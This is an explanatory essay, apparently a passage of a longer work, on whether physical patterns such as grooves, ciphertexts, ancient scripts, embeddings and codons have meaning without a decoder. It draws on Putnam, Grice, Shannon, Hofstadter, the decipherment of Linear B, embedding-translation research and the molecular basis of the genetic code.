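# Whether patterns in a physical system have meaning without something to decode them

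## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

People read some physical patterns as messages, calculations or thoughts. Examples include the grooves of a vinyl record, the bases in a strand of DNA, the voltages in a chip and the firing of neurons. Every such reading follows some rule, and a different rule would give a different reading, or none. Philosophers of language, mind, biology and computing therefore ask whether the meaning belongs to the physical pattern itself or arises only when something decodes it. A related question is whether large-scale patterns that nobody takes for messages, such as a whirlpool or a flock of birds, exist in the system or only in an observer's description of it.

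### Putnam's ant

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An ant crawling across a beach happens to trace a line that crosses itself and ends up looking like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw anybody. Putnam concludes that the line does not depict Churchill. The ability to see it as a picture of him belongs to the people who look at it.

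Ludwig (1992) sets out Putnam's reasoning in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*. Suppose a person on the same beach draws Churchill with a stick, and the result matches the ant's line exactly. The person's line is a picture of Churchill and the ant's is not, although they have the same shape, so resemblance is not sufficient for representation. It is not necessary either. A very poor drawing of Churchill is still a drawing of him if that is whom the artist meant, and the written name "Churchill" refers to him without looking like him. But the ant could also have traced the letters of the name, and they would not have referred to him either. Putnam concluded that no mark refers to anything by its own nature.

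Putnam also denied that thoughts refer by themselves, so saying that the person with the stick had Churchill in mind does not fully explain why the marks refer to him. He imagined a planet without trees, where an inhabitant finds a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has happened to form the image of a tree. The inhabitant now has a mental image exactly like an earthly person's image of a tree, but it is not an image of a tree, because nothing connects it with trees. He made the same point about a machine that converses well about the scenery of New England but has no sense organs and could not recognise an apple if it were in front of one. If apples ceased to exist, the machine would go on using the word "apple" in the same way. Putnam argued that a term refers to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links the two, and that both cases lack this connection. The Internet Encyclopedia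 of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls this requirement the causal constraint. Putnam thought that believing mental images could refer without such a connection amounted to believing in magic.

This second step is much more open to dispute than the first. Ludwig argues that it rests on a false picture of the mind, which separates what a thought is about from how it seems to the person who has it. That picture would imply that people cannot know what their own thoughts are about. Without it, Putnam's argument for the causal constraint fails, though the constraint itself might still be true. The objection concerns thoughts, so it does not change the case of the ant, whose line in the sand has the right shape but still refers to nothing.

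### Scheme, mechanism and interpreter

If marks do not refer to anything by their own nature, something else has to make them refer. This is usually called "decoding", a word that covers three different things.

A *decoding scheme* is a rule that pairs physical states with symbols or contents. The Morse table, for example, pairs a dot followed by a dash with the letter A, and it is a scheme even when nobody uses it. A *decoding mechanism* is a physical device or process that carries out a scheme, such as a record player, which turns grooves into sound whether or not anyone is listening. An *interpreter* is an agent who takes a physical thing to stand for something, such as a visitor who reads a note on the door saying "back at six" and decides to wait.

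The engineer Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical study of communication, separated the mechanism from the interpreter. His *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) drew one box for the receiver, which reconstructs the message from the signal, and another for the destination, the "person (or thing)" for whom the message is intended. In *Steps to a science of biosemiotics* (2015), the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon gives a wartime example in which the scheme, the mechanism and the interpreter are all separate. British analysts who attacked the German Enigma cipher spent almost all their effort on strings of characters that none of them could read. Once they had undone the encryption, any German speaker could read the result. The Enigma machine was a mechanism, and its settings were part of the scheme. The German speaker was the interpreter, and no amount of work on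 the permutations could replace their reading of the text.

"No meaning without decoding" is thus three claims. If "decoding" is replaced with *scheme*, the claim is true but nearly empty. A rule is only a list of pairs, so for any scratch on a wall and any sentence, some rule pairs the two. The ant's line then means Churchill under one rule and the price of tea under another. Anyone who wants schemes to settle meaning must say which schemes count. Much of the literature tries to do this, including the replies to Putnam's later theorem that an ordinary rock, on a suitable mapping, runs every program of a certain simple kind.

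If the decoder must be a *mechanism*, the claim that patterns have no meaning without one has real content, and we can test it without asking about minds. But it has the awkward consequence that if the last record player in the world breaks, every record loses its meaning, and regains it when someone mends the machine, although nothing has happened to the vinyl. A defender may answer that a *possible* player is enough. However, possible machines are almost as plentiful as rules on paper, so that answer makes the claim nearly empty again. A record player also produces sound, which is another physical pattern, so we can ask the same question about the sound.

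The claim about *interpreters* is the most demanding, since it implies that nothing had meaning before there were agents to interpret it. In *Information or noise*, Deacon accepts something close to this for the faint microwave hiss left over from the early universe, which Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up with an antenna at Bell Labs. In his account, the hiss had been there since the beginning but became information about the heat of the Big Bang only once people had the instruments and the theory to interpret it. He also thinks that writers slip from one claim to another without noticing. He objects that the code metaphor in biology seems to explain meaning by mechanism alone, while relying on an unmentioned outside mind to do the interpreting.

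### Two kinds of meaning, and information

Smoke means fire, and a tree's rings mean that it is a certain age, though nobody intended to communicate either fact. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished this sort of meaning from the sort that words have. Nobody can consistently say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". But three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor has miscounted and half the seats are empty. One can also infer from the bell, but not from the spots, that somebody meant something by it, or should have.

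Grice called the two kinds *natural* and *nonnatural* meaning. "Conventional" is a more familiar word for the second and works for words, codes and bus bells, but Grice avoided it because some gestures have nonnatural meaning without any convention behind them. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance, roughly, if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Drawing a man a picture of his wife with a lover meets this condition, because the drawing persuades him only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something. Showing him a photograph of the same scene does not, because the photograph would convince him even if he found it by accident.

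Natural and nonnatural meaning differ in whether they allow error. A *representation*, in the sense used for most of the cases below, is a state that stands for something and can therefore be right or wrong about it. Natural meaning can't be wrong. If a tree grows two rings in one year, a forester who infers its age from the ring count makes a mistake, but the rings don't misrepresent the age. The ant's line has natural meaning because it means that an ant came this way. It has no nonnatural meaning, so it can't be a good or bad likeness of Churchill.

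One of Grice's own examples suggests that natural meaning, like the other kind, can depend partly on people. In it, a speaker could make nothing of a patient's spots, although "to the doctor they meant measles". The link between the virus and the spots holds whatever anyone thinks, but whether the spots are *evidence* for a particular person depends on what that person knows. The verb "mean" can refer to either the link or the evidence, and this double use may explain some of the disagreement between Deacon and those who would say that the microwave hiss carried information all along.

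"Information" also has a separate technical sense. Shannon set meaning aside in his opening paragraphs as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He focused on the fact that the actual message is selected from a set of possible messages, because the designer of a telephone line has to provide for all of them. When all the choices are equally likely, the amount of information is the logarithm of their number, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols sends five bits per symbol, so ten symbols carry 50 bits whether they spell SEND MONEY or were typed at random. In his introduction to Shannon's theory, the mathematician Warren Weaver concluded that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equal in information (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*). So measuring the bits in a signal does not show that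 the signal is about anything. Deacon points out that Shannon's quantity is also not a property of the signal alone, since it is defined by comparing what arrived with what might have arrived.

### Description length

Shannon's measure needs a set of alternatives and their probabilities, but a later measure, *description length*, needs only the object itself. The description length of a string of symbols, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of 10,000 ones. The program "for i = 1 to 10,000, print 1" produces it, and the only part of the program that grows with the row is the number 10,000, which takes 14 binary digits. The shortest program for a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain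 more or less the whole record. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

The measure seems to depend on the programming language, and a critic might suspect that an observer has come back in by this door. The dependence has a limit. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *C* such that, for every string *x*,

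|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where K₁ and K₂ are the description lengths in the two languages. The proof takes a few lines. Write a translator in the first language for programs in the second. The shortest program in the second language, with the translator in front of it, is now a program in the first, so the first description can exceed the second by at most the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither translator depends on *x*.

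This is reassuring for long strings but much less so for short ones. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large, which makes estimates for short strings unstable. For example, a designer could build a language in which the single letter Z prints the ant's track. Kolmogorov's answer, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), was that "reasonable" languages should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is an expectation about which languages people find reasonable, and no theorem supports it. Also, no program can compute the description length of every string, though ordinary file compression gives an upper bound.

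Description length is useful here for two reasons. It lets us say that something contains a pattern without mentioning a reader, because we mean only that a description shorter than the full list exists. It also measures how much information a decoding rule contains. A rule that turns the ant's track into the text of *Hamlet* certainly exists, but the track supplies so little that the rule must contain most of the play. Description length does not establish that a pattern refers to anything. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way of splitting a string's description into a structural and a random part, and they call the structural part the "meaningful" information, but a wallpaper border has structure in that sense without being about anything.

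### Emergence, and the same question again

An *emergent property* is a large-scale property or pattern that arises from the parts of a system but that no single part has, such as the fluidity of water. This definition covers almost everything, so philosophers usually use one of two narrower ones. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon *strongly* emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and *weakly* emergent when they do follow but are unexpected given the lower-level principles. Strong emergence would mean that physics is incomplete, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Weak emergence is compatible with a wholly physical world, and Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, holds that her own version of it is too.

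Whether something is "unexpected" depends on the observer. In a 1990 note attached to the same essay, Chalmers accepted this and wrote that "Emergence is a psychological property", since it depends partly on an observer's interests and on what the observer finds hard to deduce. The physicist James Crutchfield goes at least as far in *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), where he calls detecting emergence "inherently subjective", because what looks ordered or random to observers depends on their data, memory and time, and on the class of models they use. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau tries to define weak emergence without reference to an observer. On his definition, a weakly emergent property follows from the small-scale facts only by way of a step-by-step simulation, with no shortcut, and whether a shortcut exists does not depend on anyone's surprise.

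A feature of a system is *intrinsic* if it depends only on the system itself, not on what anyone says or thinks, like a coin's mass. It is *observer-relative* if it depends on someone's interpretation, interests or choice of description, like the coin's price to a collector. "Is this pattern there, or only seen there?" is a question about whether a pattern is intrinsic or observer-relative, and so is the question about the ant. In both cases, the two sides agree on the small-scale facts, such as where each grain of sand lies. They disagree about whether those facts already include the fact that there is a pattern, or that it means something, or whether that further fact depends on an observer.

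The ant's line may have the geometric outline of a bald man with a cigar without being a picture of one. A pattern can therefore be objective and mean nothing, so an argument that patterns are real does not by itself settle whether they have meaning.

### The main answers

Four answers recur in the literature, the first three about meaning and the last about patterns. The first is that meaning always needs an interpreter, so an unread record or a signal from space means nothing until an agent takes it to stand for something. The second is that meaning is inherent in an object if any sufficiently capable intelligence would recover the same message from it. The third is that physical users and their history fix what a signal means, whether or not those users have minds. Rorot (2025) defends a realist reading of biological information built on sender, signal and receiver, and the Stanford Encyclopedia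 of Philosophy's *Biological Information* counts an animal's snake alarm as false when no snake is coming. The fourth is that patterns are objective but many, so observers choose which ones to attend to without making them up. This view comes from Daniel Dennett's work on "real patterns", though *Strengthening Weak Emergence* argues that Dennett's own version ends up depending on the observer's interests, and that James Ladyman and Don Ross later tried to remove that dependence.

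## A record in space and a cipher without its key

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives the best-known defence of the view that an object's meaning is inherent if any capable intelligence would recover it. His favourite example, in the chapter "The Location of Meaning" of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is a vinyl record. A record player turns each stretch of groove into a corresponding stretch of sound, and people readily say that the music is on the record. Nobody says that a song is in the buttons of a jukebox, because pressing two of them only triggers a song already stored in the machine.

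Hofstadter gives four reasons for treating the two differently. The music does not seem to be hidden in the record player. A listener can match pieces of groove with pieces of music as finely as they like. Other records produce other sounds on the same player, and the record is easy to separate from the player. The third reason probably matters most. A jukebox plays different songs for different buttons, but only songs already loaded into it, whereas a record player can play a piece composed after the player was made.

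Hofstadter then imagines a record without a player. A satellite carries a recording of a Bach violin sonata out of the solar system, and an alien civilisation finds it. The shape of the disc would suggest to them that somebody had made it, perhaps to carry information, and in time they might build a machine that turns the groove into sound. Hofstadter would count the record as deciphered only if the sounds also produced something like the emotions they produce in people, and he admits that nobody knows whether aliens have such emotions. He is more confident that the disc contains information. If it had landed on Earth in Bach's lifetime, probably nobody could have read it, but he thinks we would still say that the information was there.

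### Frame, outer message and inner message

Hofstadter divides a message into three layers. The *frame message* shows that an object is a message, the *outer message* shows how to decode it, and the *inner message* is what the sender wanted to convey. If someone finds a bottle on a beach, the frame message is in the seal and the dry paper inside. The outer message is in the look of the characters, which lets the finder recognize the language as Japanese. The inner message might be a call for help or a haiku.

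The sender cannot put the outer message into words. Only someone who has already recognised the script can read a line in Japanese stating that the note is in Japanese. Repeating the line in twenty languages would help in practice, but an English-speaking finder would still have to recognise the English. Any instructions for decoding would themselves need decoding, so at some point the finder has to respond to the marks in the right way without instructions. Hofstadter therefore describes the outer message as a set of triggers, like the buttons on the jukebox.

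That comparison raises a problem for Hofstadter's own view. If every message depends on triggers, then perhaps every reader is a jukebox and the meaning comes from the reader. He calls this the "jukebox" theory of meaning. The argument for it is that understanding a message first requires understanding another message about how to understand it, and so on without end. He compares this regress to Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which Achilles can never apply a rule of logic, because he always needs another rule for applying it.

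Hofstadter replies that the regress ends in the brain, a physical object that runs without being told how. This explains how anyone understands anything, but it does not refute the jukebox theory, and he agrees that our inborn equipment "is like a jukebox" in supplying what the triggers lack. His main argument is that human brains respond to the same triggers in much the same way, which is why a baby can learn any language. Suppose that jukeboxes occurred naturally all over the universe and all played the same song for A-5. He thinks we would then be right to call the song the inherent meaning of A-5. In his view, meaning belongs to an object "to the extent that it acts upon intelligence in a predictable way". He compares this to mass, which we treat as a property of the object itself because it stays the same when the object's weight changes from planet to planet.

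The analogy proves a little less than he wants. Arsenic is poisonous whether or not anybody swallows it, but being poisonous consists in what it would do to certain kinds of bodies. Similarly, predictable meaning would not depend on anyone's actual reading, which is enough to answer the claim that an unread record means nothing, but it would still depend on what readers are like.

Hofstadter himself raises the harder problem of which readers count. He imagines a meteorite that punctures the drifting record and flies on. We would call the meteorite stupid for ignoring the music. But if "intelligent" just means "gets the same meaning out of symbols as we do", then by definition all intelligent beings find the same meaning, and he accepts that his argument would then be circular. In 1979 he hoped that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers would soon supply an independent definition.

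One way to avoid the circularity is to call a reader intelligent if it is good at finding short descriptions of what it observes. This definition does not mention meaning, and it fits Hofstadter's remark that "intelligence loves patterns and balks at randomness". But we could count on such a reader to find only the patterns that shorten its description. From the disc it would recover the sound wave, and probably the notes and the repeats, but it might not find the music sad.

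### Two plaques

To test how much structure an object needs for its finders to decode it, Hofstadter imagines aliens intercepting two metal plaques. The first has one dot above another. The second has nine rows of dots, containing 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots. The aliens can get nothing from the first plaque. If they count the dots on the second, they will probably notice that each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it, which is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. The longer plaque therefore carries its own outer message. Once the aliens have the rule, they can also decode short plaques, because the rule supplies the rest of the sequence. One dot above three dots, for example, yields 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29, 47 and so on.

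The Fibonacci rule is credible because, given the first two rows, it predicts the other seven. But another rule also fits, in which the number of dots is *e* (about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms) raised to the power (*n* − 1)/2 and rounded up to a whole number. For *n* from 0 to 8, this gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34. Both rules give 55 for the next row, and they first differ at the eleventh, where the Fibonacci rule gives 89 dots and the other gives 91. Most people would prefer the Fibonacci rule because it is simpler, but for such a short list, which rule is simpler can depend on the language used to write them. More rows would decide between these two rules, but some rival rule will fit any finite number of rows.

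A long text is no help if it has no pattern. Hofstadter imagines replacing the Bach with John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, in which twenty-four performers turn the knobs of twelve radios at random. Aliens might recognise the disc as a message but find almost nothing in it to decode. A listener who knows the history of Western music can hear the piece as a revolt against tradition, but nearly all of that meaning comes from what the listener already knows.

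### A cipher with every reading

In a blog essay on the three layers, Congdon quotes a line from elsewhere in the book: "there is no such thing as an uncoded message", only messages in more and less familiar codes. If so, a cipher differs from an ordinary letter only because someone chose an unfamiliar code, and results about ciphers apply to messages in general. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon asked how much text an interceptor with unlimited time needs to rule out all but one reading.

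For one cipher, no amount is enough. With a *one-time pad*, the sender and receiver share a random string of letters at least as long as the message and use it only once. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the pad to the corresponding letter of the message, starting again at A after Z. The receiver subtracts, adding 26 to any negative result. Suppose an interceptor holds the ciphertext EQNVZ and tries two keys:

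| Ciphertext | E (4) | Q (16) | N (13) | V (21) | Z (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the key XMCKL | 23 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Result | H (7) | E (4) | L (11) | L (11) | O (14) |
| Subtract the key TQURI | 19 | 16 | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| Result | L (11) | A (0) | T (19) | E (4) | R (17) |

Every other string of five letters has its key as well, and all 26⁵ keys (nearly 12 million) are equally likely. An interceptor who thought HELLO twice as likely as LATER before seeing the ciphertext should think exactly the same afterwards. Shannon called this *perfect secrecy*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a message M given the ciphertext E is

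P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E).

Exactly one key turns any given five-letter message into EQNVZ, so P(E | M) is 1/26⁵ for every message. P(E) is therefore also 1/26⁵, so the two cancel in Bayes' theorem, leaving P(M | E) = P(M). The interceptor learns only the message's maximum length. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

EQNVZ therefore resembles the track of Putnam's ant, because its reading depends entirely on the rule. The ciphertext and the key are each random strings alone, and the message appears only when someone combines them. Unlike the ant's track, though, EQNVZ may have been intended as a message. If a sender enciphered HELLO with XMCKL, then EQNVZ was a greeting, and it would be odd to say that it stopped being one when both copies of the key burned. On Hofstadter's test, it has no meaning of its own without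 the key, because no intelligence could recover the greeting. On an account like Grice's, which bases meaning on the sender's intention, it still means hello. Ancient texts rarely force a choice between these accounts, because people expect scholars to recover roughly what the scribe meant.

### How much text is enough

Most ciphers have far fewer keys than there are possible messages, so a long enough text has only one sensible reading. In a *simple substitution*, each letter stands for another letter throughout. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key amounts to log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. But most strings are gibberish, and on a common estimate English carries only about 1.5 bits a letter. The difference, about 3.2 bits a letter, is the *redundancy* of English.

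There are 2^(4.7*N*) strings of *N* letters, and about 2^(1.5*N*) of them are passable English. The proportion that are English is therefore 2^(−3.2*N*). A wrong key turns the ciphertext into what is in effect a random string, so this is also the chance that a wrong key yields English by luck. With 2^88.4 keys to try, the expected number of wrong keys that yield English is

2^(88.4 − 3.2*N*).

This falls to one when *N* = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*, and Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* gives the same calculation for simple substitution. The change around that point is abrupt. With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key yields English is less than one in 800 billion.

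Shannon arrived at about 27 letters by a different calculation. He used a lower figure for the redundancy of English, about 2.3 bits a letter, but he also allowed for short messages not containing every letter of the alphabet and so not using the whole key. These two differences roughly cancel. Experiments supported his estimate. Messages of 30 letters nearly always had only one solution, while it was usually easy to find several for messages of 20.

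He also worked through a smaller case by hand. He opened a book at random and took the letters CREAS, from the middle of "increases", as a message in a Caesar cipher, which shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed number of places and so has only 26 keys. He used frequency tables for English to find the probability of each possible reading. After four letters, a wrong reading was still more probable than the right one, at 63 per cent against 37, but the fifth letter ruled it out.

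All this assumes that the interceptor knows the cipher is a simple substitution, knows the message is in English, and can judge how probable any piece of English is. Shannon did not think the first assumption was a serious restriction, because an interceptor who doesn't know the type of cipher can treat it as an extra part of the key. An unknown language can be treated the same way. If the message might be in any of 7,000 languages, that adds about 13 bits to the key, and four or five more letters of text would make up for it. But this works only if the interceptor knows the statistics of all those languages. Shannon remarked that for messages between "Martian invaders", the prior probabilities would be too uncertain to have any significance. Aliens who found a human record would have the same problem.

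The redundancy of English also varies. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, cite a figure of about one bit a letter, which would reduce the unicity distance to about 24 letters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the number of bits a language model needed to encode the next character kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters of preceding text, and was higher for poems than for web pages. Someone with a 28-letter cryptogram cannot use regularities that stretch over thousands of characters, so the lowest estimates of information per letter exaggerate what a short text can settle.

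In a language with no redundancy, where every letter was equally frequent and independent of its neighbours, nobody could solve a simple substitution cipher, however long the text, because any rearrangement of the alphabet would turn one message into another that was just as probable. Shannon showed that a cipher is unbreakable in this way only if switching from one key to another maps the language onto itself and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. English lacks this symmetry. E is common, Q is rare, and U nearly always follows Q, so with enough text only one way of matching the cipher letters to the alphabet fits.

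These results help with a worry that Hofstadter mentions, that a difficult decoding may put in more information than it pulls out. Shannon had in mind the secret messages that people claimed to find in Shakespeare and in a manuscript attributed to Roger Bacon, now known as the Voynich manuscript. The analysts might have read those messages into the texts. He advised trusting a solution if the text is much longer than the unicity distance of the proposed system, and suspecting it otherwise. An analyst who allows many exceptions and optional steps is using a very large key, and may need more text than exists. An analyst's knowledge of English also supplies a great deal of information, but it is the same for every cryptogram, just as a record player uses the same needle for every disc.

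### Lost scripts and a message from Mars

Hofstadter locates meaning in ancient texts mainly because their decipherment seems inevitable to him. He thinks that if one team had not deciphered a text, another would have, with the same result. Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, is a good test of this claim because its decipherers had no bilingual text like the Rosetta Stone. In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober noticed sets of words that began alike and ended differently. She inferred that the language had inflections and that certain signs shared a consonant or a vowel. Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended her method into a grid of related signs. In 1952 he guessed that some words found only on the Cretan tablets were names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos and Amnisos. He used the sounds in those names to work out the sounds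 of other signs in the grid, and the language turned out to be Greek, although he had expected one related to Etruscan.

The archaeologist Carl Blegen almost immediately tested Ventris's sound values on a tablet from Pylos that had played no part in the decipherment. The signs spelled *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods", next to drawings of three-legged cauldrons, and the words next to drawings of other vessels gave the right number of handles. This is good evidence that Ventris had not read the Greek into the tablets. But the tablets alone gave him only the relations between signs. He got the sounds from place names that had survived into later Greek, and the meanings from a language that people still knew.

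Without such help, decipherers can get stuck. The older Cretan script Linear A shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can read much of it aloud, at least roughly. Yet in the seventy years after Ventris's success, no identification of its language won general acceptance. Decipherers lacked a known language to match it with. A shortage of text does not fully explain the failure, since several thousand signs of Linear A survive. A script of 90 signs has a key of about 459 bits, so if each sign had just two bits of redundancy, 230 signs of a *known* language would be enough to determine the key. Scholars disagree even about the frame message of the Indus civilisation's inscriptions, which average about five signs. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that they were not writing.

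With some historical codes, knowledge of the language can partly replace a missing key. In *Solving Historical Dictionary Codes with a Neural Language Model*, Chu, Valenti and Knight (2020) worked on letters between the American general James Wilkinson and agents of the Spanish Crown, written in a code that replaced whole words. Their program searched for word sequences that a language model rated as probable, and it deciphered 75.1 per cent of the coded words correctly. This method relies heavily on knowledge that the reader supplies.

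In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message for *A Sign in Space*, a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis to rehearse receiving a real one. Three observatories on Earth picked it up. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days, but decoding it took more than a year. The extracted data formed an image of white dots on black, and ESA reports that people shared hundreds of interpretations, including versions in Braille and Morse code, three-dimensional objects and origami. On 7 June 2024, Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter from the United States, sent de Paulis the solution, a picture of five amino acids.

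*A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, published by De Paulis, gives the solver's account. The solver treated the dots as the starting state of a *cellular automaton*, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule. The rule, which drew on instructions in the message's header, divided the grid into two-by-two blocks. Whenever a block held exactly one dot, the dot moved to the next corner of the block. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots formed molecular diagrams for a single frame. Clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots stood for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, which have those atomic numbers. Running the rule backwards for 6,625 steps restored the original image.

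The Chaffins almost certainly did not read the amino acids into the dots. Choosing one frame out of 6,625 allows less than 13 bits of freedom, and the solver described the rule as the simplest reversible one of its type. With so few choices, five well-formed molecules are unlikely to have turned up by chance.

The test was easier than a real one would be, though, because the participants knew from the start that there was a message, and the diagrams follow the conventions of human chemists, which the solver called universal, adding "hopefully" in brackets. No one has settled what the picture means. ESA wrote in October 2024 that its interpretation "remains open", and asked whether it was a peaceful message or a recipe for destruction. Green Bank Observatory's *A Sign in Space* also calls the meaning open-ended, and quotes de Paulis saying that she wanted to "foster multiple interpretations",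 so there may be no further intended message to find.

### Translation without a dictionary

Research on neural networks tests, on a larger scale, what people can recover from structure alone. A *text embedding* is a list of numbers, often 768 of them, that a network assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two networks can give the same sentence completely different lists. Anyone who has both networks' lists for the same sentences can easily work out a translation between them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked out a translation without any matching pairs.

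Their method, vec2vec, starts with two collections of embeddings, one from each network, made from different texts. It trains a translator to meet several conditions at once. Translated embeddings must be hard for another network to distinguish from genuine ones. An embedding translated there and back must end up close to where it started, and translation must preserve the similarities between embeddings. The researchers trained each translator on a million texts per network and tested it by looking for the right match among 8,192 candidates. For networks built on different base models, the closest candidate was the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. When they dropped the similarity condition in one test, the success rate fell from 91 per cent to zero.

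The method needs a lot of data. For one pair of networks, its success rate was 81 per cent with 50,000 embeddings from the first network and 1 per cent with 10,000. For some pairs, the rate was also only 1 per cent on hospital records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training texts. When translating into the space of CLIP, a network trained partly on images, the method found the right match at most 35 per cent of the time. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

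*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or improved on these results with a simpler method, using 60,000 samples and an ordinary processor. The method sorts each collection into clusters and measures how similar each cluster is to every other. It then looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best, and uses that pairing to fit a translation that is close to a pure rotation. One could match two maps without place names in the same way, using only the distances between towns. This works because towns are irregularly spaced. If the only towns were four at the corners of a square, several ways of laying one map over the other would fit equally well, and the distances could not determine which was right. The same symmetry protects Shannon's unbreakable ciphers.

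This work bears on Hofstadter's worry about circularity. Jha and colleagues see their results as support for a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that different neural networks converge on the same underlying structure. If they are right, different decoders do have similar internal structure, and researchers can check this without first deciding what the structure means. But these networks all learned from text or captions written by people, so their agreement is good evidence about decoders with similar training and only weak evidence about aliens.

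### What the structure is about

Even a perfect translator of this kind would only match one network's embedding of "apple" with the other's, without connecting either embedding to apples. Two copies of Putnam's machine could flawlessly translate each other's conversation about New England, but on his view neither machine would refer to anything.

Jha and colleagues did recover subject matter. For some pairs of networks, they extracted information from as many as 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails, given only the translated embeddings. But they could query the target network with English sentences, so they already knew which texts went with which embeddings there. If they had had only the two sets of embeddings, they could have aligned them without learning anything about the emails' subject matter. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) describes a way for a language model to reason about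 other kinds of data without training on paired examples, but the method still uses ten pairs, in effect a very small dictionary, to fit the map between the two.

The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell. If we know only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are, because we can define relations with that structure on any collection of the right size. The Fibonacci plaque might be about generations of rabbits, the spirals of a sunflower, or only numbers. To find out which, we would need more than the pattern, such as a fact about who made it and why. Ventris had the names of towns, and Blegen had drawings of tripods. But Putnam's argument about the ant applies to those drawings too, because they were pictures of tripods only because a scribe at Pylos had drawn them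 as tripods.

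## The genetic code: a decoder with no mind

Unlike the tripods at Pylos, which a scribe drew, the first genes had no author. Cells, which contain the oldest known decoding mechanism, were building proteins from sequences of bases for more than three billion years before anyone could interpret those sequences. The word "code" in "genetic code" is only a metaphor if all meaning needs an interpreter, but it is literal if a decoding mechanism is enough.

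### From codon to amino acid

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which cells normally use 20 kinds. To make a protein, a cell first uses an enzyme to copy the bases of a gene into a strand of *messenger RNA*. A large molecular machine called the ribosome then moves along the strand three bases, or one *codon*, at a time. The four bases can form 64 codons. In the standard code, 61 correspond to amino acids and three end the chain. RNA has the base U where DNA has T, but biologists often use the DNA spelling for both.

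Small molecules called *transfer RNAs*, or tRNAs, match codons with amino acids. One end of a tRNA has three bases, the anticodon, which pair with a codon. The other end carries an amino acid. When the anticodon fits the codon in the ribosome, the ribosome adds the tRNA's amino acid to the chain. At a stop codon, a protein called a release factor binds instead and frees the chain.

Enzymes called *synthetases* attach the amino acids to the tRNAs. Most organisms have about 20, one for each amino acid, and each synthetase binds only certain tRNAs. The ribosome checks the fit between codon and anticodon but hardly checks the amino acid. François Chapeville, Fritz Lipmann and others showed this in 1962. They chemically changed cysteine that was already attached to tRNAs into a different amino acid, alanine. The ribosomes then added alanine where they would normally have added cysteine. The synthetases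 and tRNAs are therefore the physical basis of the genetic code, in the sense of a table pairing codons with amino acids.

Francis Crick predicted something like tRNA in 1955. He saw no chemical reason why a particular group of bases should attract a particular amino acid, so he proposed an "adaptor" molecule to connect them. An adaptor could in principle connect any codon with any amino acid. With 21 possible entries for each codon (20 amino acids and "stop"), there are 21⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁸⁴, possible codon tables. Experiments support the idea that the two ends of the adaptor are largely independent. Zürcher, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism*, changed the anticodons of 39 tRNAs from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to fit TCG, a codon for serine. Of the 22 that worked at that codon, 19 still carried their old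 amino acid.

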